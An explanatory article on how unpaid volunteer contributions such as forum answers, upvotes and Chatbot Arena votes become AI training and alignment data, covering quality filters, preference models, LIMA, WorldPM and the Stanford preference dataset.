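# Volunteer Work in AI Alignment Data: How Much There Is and What Happens When It Stops

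## What counts as volunteer work, and where it enters AI training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, and volunteers wrote a good deal of it. People answer strangers' questions on Reddit and Stack Exchange, vote on the answers, edit Wikipedia, moderate forums, subtitle videos and describe images for blind readers. Most of them do it without pay, and many do it to be useful to someone. AI developers collect the results and train models on them. The models learn facts this way, but they also learn how to behave, including what a helpful answer looks like, which of two replies people prefer and what a community will tolerate. The volunteers therefore contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, though few of them had that in mind.

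How much alignment data volunteers supply depends heavily on what counts as volunteer work and what counts as alignment data. People use both terms loosely.

### Prosocial labor and its neighbors

Prosocial labor is unpaid, voluntary work that a person does at least partly to benefit other people. Volunteer data is the text, votes, labels or captions this work produces, however anyone later uses them.

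*Informal Volunteering* (Barford, Karkee and O'Higgins, 2026), a report for the International Labour Organization and United Nations Volunteers, uses the nearest official definition of volunteer work: "non-compulsory work performed for others without pay". An international conference of labor statisticians adopted this wording in 2013. The "others" can be anyone outside the volunteer's own household or family, including businesses. Volunteers can still receive expenses and a small stipend, up to a third of local wages. One hour of work in four weeks is enough to count. Online help qualifies, and the report lists giving advice as an example. By this definition, an evening spent explaining tax forms to strangers online is volunteer work, although many informal helpers don't call what they do volunteering, according to the report.

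Researchers who study the economics of AI often use a much broader term, data labor, which Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) define in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The term belongs to a line of thought that treats the data people generate as a product of their labor. *Data Leverage* (2020) traces this view to Posner and Weyl. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the term to crowdwork, content moderation, behavior logs and the output of professional writers and artists. Whether something is data labor depends on what happens to the record afterwards, so a forum post from 2012 may have become data labor only when a company found a way to make money from it. Prosocial labor instead depends on the person's situation at the time of writing, and it excludes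 paid annotation, professional writing and the traces of ordinary product use.

When they hear that humans train AI, most people picture paid annotators, who write example answers or compare model responses under contract and to detailed instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a market in which vendors deliver data in weekly batches and one of the smaller contracts costs about $500,000. *ChatGPT is Awesome and Scary*, by the data researcher who blogs as nmvg, notes that only 40 labelers helped make InstructGPT, the model whose methods ChatGPT followed, while much of the internet-using population had probably contributed to the text it was trained on. Annotators differ from volunteers in being paid, but not always in the work they do. Volunteers built OpenAssistant and Aya, two open collections of prompts and answers for training chatbots, by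 doing work much like what the vendors sell.

Journalism, fiction and commercial illustration also end up in training data, often through the same web crawl that collects forum posts. Someone pays the people who make this work, but usually not the AI company. Li and colleagues use the term "livelihood overlap" for how much producing the data helps a person make a living. They put Wikipedia editing near the low end of the scale, and artwork and program code near the high end. The placement of code is debatable, because a hobbyist who maintains a free software library and a salaried engineer can produce files that look the same in a dataset. Awareness doesn't separate volunteers from paid workers well either, since journalists and Wikipedia editors both know that a website stores their words but may not know that the words train models.

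People also leave data behind when they use a product, such as clicks, search queries and location traces. Even a single click can change a model's parameters, as *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. The standard example is reCAPTCHA, the test that asks users to read text or pick out objects in images to prove they are human. According to *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the answers have helped Google's image search, the text recognition behind Google Books and Waymo's driverless cars. Nobody paid the people who gave those answers, but they were trying to get past the test, not to help someone else.

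Upvotes are hard to classify because the person clicking may want to help later readers find a clear answer or may simply enjoy agreeing. It makes sense to count votes as volunteer data, since voting systems are meant to sort answers for other readers. But a click is weaker evidence that someone wanted to help than a four-paragraph answer is.

### Unpaid and altruistic

The statisticians' definition is based on pay rather than motive, so unpaid work can count even if it isn't altruistic. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) groups people's reasons for creating material into financial, social and intrinsic ones. The social reasons include displaying one's knowledge, developing a personal brand and building a following. The intrinsic reasons include contributing to public knowledge, but also practicing a skill and making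 something for one's own use. A programmer who answers two hundred questions on Stack Overflow in the months before a job search has done unpaid work and probably helped a lot of people, but may have done it with recruiters in mind.

People who volunteer offline also have mixed motives. Barford and colleagues distinguish "getting by", the mutual support of neighbors, from "getting on", the personal advancement that more often plays a part when people volunteer through an organization. Online communities build some personal incentives into their design. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, describe Wikipedia and Reddit as running mainly on intrinsic motivation, with badges, reputation systems and recognition as light additions.

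The difference between unpaid and altruistic work matters when estimating how much alignment data comes from volunteers. Unpaid contributions can be counted, at least roughly, because entire websites rely on them. Counting altruistic contributions would require a record of why each person wrote, which training datasets don't include. The words "at least partly" in the definition of prosocial labor are a compromise that includes a programmer who also hopes to impress recruiters but excludes someone who posts only to advertise a shop. In practice, though, estimates of volunteer data will nearly always be estimates of unpaid data, so they give an upper limit on the amount of prosocial data.

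### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, and each stage needs different data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute, unlike most commercial developers, documented every stage in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and released the data along with the models.

Before training starts, developers choose which web pages to keep using a quality filter, a small classifier that learns from examples of good text and ordinary web text and then scores every page. OpenAI once used a cruder method, collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to if the link had at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally of votes. As nmvg notes, this meant that people who had voted on Reddit contributed to AI training even if they had never written anything online.

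In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. For Olmo 3, this was 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter run on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix that often includes questions and answers. The mix for the previous generation, Olmo 2, included text from Stack Exchange. The composition listed in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) implies that the largest version of that mix contained the same 1.26 billion tokens of Stack Exchange text four times.

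In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, each made of a prompt and an example of a good response. Ettinger and colleagues took some of their prompts from OpenAssistant and Aya, but replaced the volunteers' responses with ones written by another AI model, DeepSeek R1.

Preference modeling uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers use comparisons, Lambert explains, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The better response need not be correct, as long as it is better than the other. A preference model trained on such pairs learns to score any response. Some developers skip this model and tune the language model directly on the pairs. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a strong model supplied the better response in each pair and a much weaker one supplied the worse.

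In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses and learns to favor those that receive a high reward. The data for this stage consists of prompts and a way to score the responses, such as a preference model, a known answer to a math problem, tests for a program, or a second language model acting as judge. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and responses. They learn from texts labeled, for example, "acceptable" or "harmful", and a moderator's decision to remove a post can provide such a label.

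### Alignment data, narrow and wide

Alignment data is data that developers use to shape how a model behaves. In the narrow sense, it consists of demonstrations, preference pairs and safety labels, and there is little of it compared with pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for all of Olmo 3's post-training (the stages from supervised fine-tuning onward) at about 45 billion tokens. Pretraining used roughly 130 times as much.

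The wide sense also includes the pretraining text and the filters that teach a model how a helpful person writes. The case for including them is that a model trains on millions of patient explanations before its first alignment demonstration, and the later stages build on what it has already learned. Some researchers make a stronger claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that alignment training mostly teaches it which style to use. If that is even partly right, a count of demonstrations and preference pairs leaves out much of the data behind a model's good conduct.

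The wide sense of alignment data needs a limit, because parts catalogs and court filings shape a model too, and the term means nothing if it covers all text. A workable limit is to include only text in which one person is visibly trying to help, inform or correct another, together with the filters that favor such text. Two careful people would still draw that line differently. Data in the narrow sense is much easier to count, but by that definition volunteers would have contributed little more than some of the prompts to a model like Olmo 3.

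### One answer, four uses

Suppose that in 2016 a nurse posts in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for plain answers to puzzling questions. She explains why a fever makes people shiver, and a few hundred readers upvote her answer.

Her paragraph can first serve as pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and cut about 250 billion documents down to 9.7 billion by removing spam, duplicates and other unwanted pages. If a copy of her thread is among those that remain, the model may train on her words as she wrote them.

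The same paragraph can help define good writing for a quality filter. This is probably the least visible of the four uses, and it affects the most text. The positive examples for Olmo 3's filter included ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from that forum, alongside three collections of chatbot-style instructions and conversations. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of general web text. The developers ran the filter over the whole collection, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times. A clinic's website that the nurse never saw therefore has a better chance of being included if it reads a little like her answer.

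Volunteer posts are also used in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues took posts and comments from Reddit forums they judged academically relevant and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. In a trial run, replacing half of the web text with such questions raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 points. If the nurse's forum was included, her explanation of shivering could now be a question with four options, possibly with none of her original wording.

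Finally, a developer can form a preference pair from her answer and a reply with fewer votes. Olmo 3's developers used model-written pairs instead, so her answer would be used this way only for some other model.

Few answers will pass through every stage of training, and nmvg concedes that most models would be nearly unchanged if one person's data disappeared. But counting each stage separately will miss that the same volunteers contribute to several.

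### What "unacknowledged" means

Volunteer data is unacknowledged when nobody asked the contributor for consent, no name stays attached to the contribution, and the model's documentation does not mention it. Some contributions meet only some of these conditions. The people who wrote for OpenAssistant knew they were helping to train a chatbot, but the nurse did not. Her username is gone by the time her paragraph becomes a quiz item, though the Olmo 3 documentation names Reddit and ELI5 as sources. A commercial model's documentation would probably not name even those, since commercial services do not currently disclose their training data, as Wührl and colleagues note.

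Efforts to make developers more open can also miss volunteers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) grades AI companies on what they disclose, and its indicator for the use of human labor applies to data "created by or on behalf of the developer". A company could therefore earn the point with a fair description of its paid annotators, without mentioning the volunteers who answered questions on a forum.

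## Votes as preference data

A vote is about the smallest contribution a volunteer can make to a forum, but votes produce a kind of data that AI developers need. When readers upvote one answer to a question more than another, they create the kind of comparison that companies otherwise pay annotators to make.

### From vote counts to a preference model

A developer can turn votes into training data with little work and without reading any of the text. To make a preference pair, the developer takes a question with at least two answers, subtracts each answer's downvotes from its upvotes, picks two answers whose totals differ, and marks the one with the higher total as better.

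Many questions yield no usable preference data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no upvotes.

The developer then trains a preference model on the pairs, and it gives each answer a single number as its score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two such scores into a prediction. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that people prefer A is:

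P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the answer that voters preferred:

loss = −ln P(better over worse) = ln(1 + e^(s(worse) − s(better)))

Suppose the nurse's explanation of shivering has 310 upvotes and 20 downvotes, for a net of 290, and a vaguer reply has a net of 35. Her answer therefore counts as the better one. Early in training, the model scores her answer 0.4 and the vaguer one 1.2. This gives her answer a 31% chance of being the preferred one, and the loss is 1.17. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to raise her score and lower the other. The size of the change depends on the probability the model gave to the wrong answer,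 which here is 69%. Many pairs later, the scores might be 1.9 and −0.1. The model now gives her answer an 88% chance and the loss is 0.13, so training on this pair would change the parameters much less.

This process discards the vote counts, so 290 votes against 35 produces the same label as 36 against 35. *VPO* (2024) proposes a method that uses both totals to set the model's target probability. It isn't clear how much the margin matters. Wang and colleagues sorted their pairs by margin, from one or two votes up to eleven or more, and trained a model on each group. The model trained on the narrowest margins did worst on one benchmark and best on another.

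### Preference-model pretraining

Training on votes at scale goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. Good human comparisons were expensive, and the datasets they wanted to use held only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on those small datasets. In this stage, the model learned from millions of public comparisons.

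Most of the comparisons came from Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores, and they skipped questions that had no such pair.

The logarithm removes small differences between popular answers, so 100 and 110 upvotes both give a score of 7. It also gives the asker's opinion a lot of weight when there are few votes. For example, an answer with 6 net votes scores 3, and an accepted answer with 4 scores 2 plus 1 for acceptance, so they tie and form no pair. Wang and colleagues instead count acceptance as one extra upvote, so the same two answers stand at 6 and 5 and form a pair.

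Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, about 70% of the mix. Reddit supplied 1.1 million, from forums that the researchers judged to have the best data, and Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million, from edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

With the extra stage, the model needed fewer purpose-made comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Askell and colleagues tested this on human rankings of summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 pairs of task data, the stage made models above about a billion parameters clearly more accurate, but not smaller ones. The large models gained less with 5,000 pairs. The votes and the tests had little subject matter in common, so the models had apparently learned something general about better and worse answers.

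Askell and colleagues got better results when they labeled the two answers in each comparison separately, one as good and the other as bad. This raised accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. They suspected that a model trained on the full ranking learns how one community's votes rank answers and must later unlearn it. An experiment with artificial symbols supported this. The more the ranking in the first stage of training differed from the final one, the less the first stage helped, and when the difference was large enough, it did more harm than good.

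They also had to train the model to imitate the better answer while it learned to score answers. Without this, pretraining on votes helped when task data was very scarce but eventually made the model worse than one that skipped this pretraining. They guessed that a model trained only to predict the winner learns trivial cues, such as length.

### WorldPM: fifteen million pairs

Askell and colleagues showed that votes help when other data is scarce, but not whether more votes keep helping. Wang and colleagues studied that question with much more data and larger models. They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each trained model picked the better answer. Guessing would score about 50.

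| Source of training pairs | Human preferences | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Mathematics section of Stack Exchange | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| ArmoRM, an existing open preference model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

Stack Exchange was the best of the three forums on every test. It also beat ArmoRM on human preferences, although its voters were not judging chatbots. The mathematics section alone did about as well as the whole site, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that preferences carry over from one subject to another. They also discarded pairs in which an existing preference model disagreed with the voters. This improved the Quora data on every benchmark but made much less difference to Stack Exchange, probably because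 its volunteer moderators are stricter and had already removed many poor answers.

They next gathered as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million, and trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. More votes helped with some abilities and not with others:

- Detecting flawed answers improved steadily at every model size. These tests used answers with planted factual errors, and well-written answers that were off topic or incomplete.
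- Recognizing correct answers in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge improved consistently only in the 72-billion-parameter model. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests.
- Predicting subjective preferences did not improve with more data, whether the judges were members of the public, trained annotators or GPT-4.
- Safety results were mixed. The models stayed good at recognizing harmful requests but, late in training, did worse on harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

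The result on subjective preferences is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to learn human taste from forums. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to style. As training went on, their models gave less weight to length and formatting, while many of the judges still rewarded both. After they corrected statistically for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but extra data still brought no gain, for reasons they leave open.

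A preference model trained on votes can also serve as a starting point for training on purpose-made comparisons, so votes can replace some paid annotation, though they help less when a company already has plenty of it. On one programming test, training on votes first raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 60.8 to 69.3 when it had about 7,000 purpose-made comparisons, but only from 72.2 to 73.5 when it had about 800,000.

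Qwen has plenty of its own preference data, but still gained from using WorldPM. Wang and colleagues trained two preference models on the company's data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They report that WorldPM brought gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests. Programming (7.9 points), instruction following (5.0) and creative writing (4.6) fall within that range, but mathematics gained only 2.3 points and open-ended question answering 1.1. The internal tests follow the method of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI model judges the answers, so they don't directly measure whether people liked the answers better.

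These gains also matter less because developers can increasingly check mathematics and code automatically, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers therefore need preference models mainly for subjective questions, on which millions of additional votes made no difference.

### Correcting for time: the Stanford dataset

Comparing vote totals favors answers posted early. An answer posted in the first ten minutes can collect votes from everyone who visits, while a better one posted the next day may appear after most readers have left. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, uses timestamps to account for this. It contains 385,000 pairs from 18 forums.

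A comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later and still has the higher score, because it had less time to collect votes. If the earlier comment has the higher score, there is no way to know whether it was better or just more visible, so the dataset leaves the pair out. For example, a comment posted at 11 o'clock with 80 points is preferred over one posted at 9 o'clock with 50, but if the scores were swapped, the pair would be left out.

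The dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, gives the other conditions. The builders chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value replies for being helpful. They used unedited posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and comments with a score of at least 2. They left out comments by moderators and by the person asking, and took at most 50 comments per post. About a quarter of the resulting pairs are about cooking and baking, while the strictly moderated history forum supplies less than 1%.

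A model with 3 billion parameters predicted the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% of the time on individual forums. The builders advise against using a model trained on one forum to judge an unrelated one, for example using a cooking model on a car forum. This advice is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that models transfer easily between subjects. The results may differ because Wang's models were larger and were trained on Stack Exchange, where the same norms apply across many subjects, but nobody has run the two tests side by side. The builders also suggest keeping only pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, whereas score margins made little difference on Stack Exchange.

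These votes are still in use, so an upvote on a bread recipe in 2019 could be influencing a research model in 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the dataset for alignment experiments, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) combines its Explain Like I'm Five portion with rated answers from Stack Exchange. A successor, Hugging Face's *SHP-2*, covers both Reddit and Stack Exchange and has more than a million rows.

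Developers can also extract preferences from volunteers' writing without votes, relying on the writer's judgment instead. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn posts and other web text into questions and write several answers to each. A second model scored the answers using the original text as a reference. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, the resulting model won 35.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 26.6% for the same training method with a standard set of prompts.

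### Chatbot Arena: voting on AI answers

Forum voters judge what other people wrote, usually without thinking about AI, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena knowingly vote on AI models' answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere started this public website in 2023. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, declares a draw or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

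*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The organizers use the Bradley-Terry formula here too, but they score models instead of single answers and publish a ranking based on the scores. Visitors must accept terms that allow the organizers to publish the data, a form of consent that forum voters never gave. It is less certain whether these visitors are volunteers in the sense of prosocial labor. The organizers offered more than 50 models for free to attract people, and someone who came for a free chatbot may vote without much thought for anyone else.

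The format has spread to programming and scientific questions, according to *DSArena* (2026), which adds a version for data analysis in which people compare entire reports.

Arena's votes were meant for evaluation, but they also work as training data. Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 votes publicly. Companies can also collect the questions that visitors put to their own models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows what a company could gain from the data, but not which companies have trained on it. Because the test used questions like those Arena's visitors ask, the model may not have improved in general.

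Meta clearly tried to win votes in April 2025, when it entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the organizers described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

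The same month, Singh and colleagues argued that the largest companies were getting most of the benefit from a community's unpaid work. They examined 2 million comparisons and estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The main reasons were that the site showed the big companies' models more often and retired fewer of them. A few companies could also test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

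The organizers, who now call the project Arena, disputed parts of this. They objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of this disagreement seems to be about definitions. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to the organizers' number. On either count, proprietary models received well over half of the data.

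The dispute over private testing is harder to settle by counting. According to the news site The Decoder, the organizers replied publicly that they try, within their capacity, to meet every company's request for tests and that they rank only publicly released models. They also denied that submitting many versions automatically gives an advantage. Willison found this reply disappointing because a company can still try dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest. His argument is stronger because, even if the organizers measured the released model afresh, the company would have selected it for pleasing Arena's voters, and companies with fewer private tests would have less chance to do the same.

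The project has since become a company. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on the community's feedback (杨, 2026, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*). By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. Individuals still use the site for free and provide their judgments in return.

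### What votes measure badly

Preference models treat a vote as a sign of quality, and it is often a sign of something else.

Time is the best understood problem, and only the Stanford dataset's rule was designed to correct for it. The rules Askell and Wang used to choose pairs compare vote totals without regard to when the answers appeared, so some of their "better" answers were probably just posted earlier. Even the Stanford rule doesn't correct for a related problem, which is that Reddit shows scores publicly and a high score attracts more upvotes, as the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face acknowledges. A few lucky votes can therefore put a comment ahead, and the total is not what readers would have produced by voting independently.

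Humor can distort votes on any forum where people go partly to be entertained. A good joke about a burst pipe can collect more votes than instructions for shutting off the water, and a model trained on those votes will then learn to treat the joke as the better response. The Stanford builders tried to avoid this by choosing forums that value helpfulness. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, included forums for shower thoughts and mildly interesting pictures alongside ones for science and history. Jokes could partly explain why Reddit data predicted human preferences so poorly in the WorldPM comparison, though Wang and colleagues didn't test for that.

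Popular answers can also be wrong. Most comments in the Stanford dataset cite no sources, and its builders warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual. This matters most in medical and legal advice forums, where voters often can't check an answer any better than the person who asked.

Voters on Stack Exchange somewhat favor longer answers, which is reasonable, since longer answers often take more effort. But early in training, the WorldPM models relied on length more than the voters did. They picked the winner 82% of the time when it was the longer answer and only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter winners then rose slowly as the models saw more data. A developer who trains on a small set of votes may therefore end up with a model that exaggerates the voters' mild preference for length. Arena's voters are also sensitive to style. Correcting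 for length and formatting changed the results considerably on their votes, but hardly at all on those of trained annotators who followed written guidelines.

The voters are also a narrow group. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from rich, Western, English-speaking countries, and most of Stack Exchange's content is about programming and mathematics. Arena had votes in more than 100 languages by early 2024, but 77% of its conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. Collecting more votes from the same people would give a more precise estimate of their preferences, but it would not make the data more representative of other people.

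Voters' taste also changes over time. Many models on Arena are frozen versions that voters judge over many months, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses their votes to conclude that people's standards have risen. An answer that won its comparison in 2023 might get "both are bad" today, but in a training set it still counts as the better one.

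## Written answers as examples of good behavior

A developer can learn from votes only which of two answers readers liked better. The answers are patient explanations written for a person who asked, which a developer would otherwise have to pay for. Models learn from these explanations directly, by imitating them, and indirectly, through filters that use them as examples of good writing. Developers also collect the volunteers' questions.

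### LIMA and its thousand examples

The best-known case of imitation is LIMA, a chatbot built to find out how few demonstrations a model needs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from the community websites Stack Exchange, wikiHow (a collection of how-to articles that anyone can edit) and r/WritingPrompts (a Reddit forum where people write stories from premises that others post).

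| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of all response text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |
| Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | 92 | 1% |

The last column follows from the other two. Because wikiHow articles are long, the community websites account for about 90% of the text LIMA learned to imitate, somewhat more than their share of the examples. (The researchers trimmed the longest texts, so the true figure is probably a little lower.)

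Zhou and colleagues chose the Stack Exchange answers automatically. They set aside five niche sites, divided the other 174 into science and technology sites and all others, and sampled 200 answers from each group so that the largest sites didn't dominate. On each site they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, referred to other answers, or were written in the first person. They also removed links and images.

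The rule against the first person suited the aim of making the responses sound like an AI assistant, but it also removed much of what marks an answer as one person's work. If the nurse had posted her explanation of shivering on Stack Exchange and mentioned "my patients", the filter would have discarded it, however good the explanation was.

wikiHow needed less work because its moderators had already made the articles consistent. The researchers drew a category and then an article, used the title as the prompt, and changed openings such as "This article" to "The following answer".

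Zhou and colleagues selected Reddit examples by hand because they observed that witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than informative ones. They read through the most upvoted posts in r/WritingPrompts and picked 150. They also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, to test the model, but left out the answers, which they considered unreliable.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 AI-written examples. These models are now long out of date, but the results were striking in 2023, when companies were collecting human feedback on a very large scale.

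Zhou and colleagues took the result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they proposed in the same paper. They reasoned that a thousand examples could teach a model little beyond style.

The result supports that conclusion better for ordinary requests than for difficult ones. LIMA's training data had only 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, all written by the researchers. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The test also somewhat favored the model, because the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They had split into two groups to keep training and test prompts apart, but they acknowledge that the groups had significant contact.

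In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested volunteers' answers separately. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's responses about half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. So volunteers' answers made good demonstrations only after selection, although the experiment doesn't show whether the votes or the style rules contributed more to the difference.

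### Reddit summaries and questions in early experiments

Three years before LIMA, OpenAI used Reddit posts in one of the first large experiments on learning from human feedback. Many Reddit users end a long post with a one-sentence summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", as a courtesy to readers. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues filtered a public dataset of about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, roughly two thirds of which were about relationships.

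The users' own summaries served as demonstrations and as the baseline. Paid contractors then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a preference model on their choices. Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users. Imitation alone brought models close to the volunteers' level, and adding the paid comparisons took them past it. Askell and colleagues later used the contractors' comparisons as one of the tests for their vote-trained models.

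Explain Like I'm Five had a similar role in *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Nearly all the questions came from the forum, but paid contractors wrote the roughly 6,000 demonstrations the model imitated and made about 21,500 comparisons. The forum's top-voted answers served only as a benchmark, and evaluators preferred the model's answers to them 69% of the time. This is weak evidence that the forum's answers were poor, because Reddit users had written them for free, often from memory, for readers who wanted something simple, while the model had a search engine.

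### A hundred thousand answers as a standard of quality

Imitation requires a developer to show the model each volunteer's answer, but a quality filter can use the same answer to help select trillions of tokens that the volunteer never wrote. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced the most influential filter of this kind in *DataComp-LM*, a project for testing ways of choosing pretraining data.

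They built the filter in four steps:

1. They collected 200,000 examples of good text. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly AI-written instructions and responses. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, with each example joining a question to its top-scoring answer. They required at least three comments on the question and a score of at least 5 for the best one, and broke ties in favor of the longest.
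2. They sampled 200,000 ordinary web pages as the contrasting examples.
3. They trained a fastText classifier, a small and very fast program that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text, to tell the two groups apart.
4. They scored every page in a large web collection and kept the top 10%.

Nobody had to read the pages or define "quality". To check the choice of examples, Li and colleagues rebuilt the filter with examples from other sources and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages each filter selected. The middle column shows the average score on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. On MMLU, guessing scores about 25.

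| Examples of good text | 22-test average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages that Reddit users linked to | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Written answers to questions were a better guide than an encyclopedia or the pages Reddit users had recommended, so Reddit users' own writing was more useful here than their links. But half of the winning mix was AI-written, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each half.

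Li and colleagues also found that people's direct judgments of page quality were of limited use for picking training data. This counts slightly against the idea that the filter captures human standards, since a page can be useful to a model even if a careful reader would not admire it.

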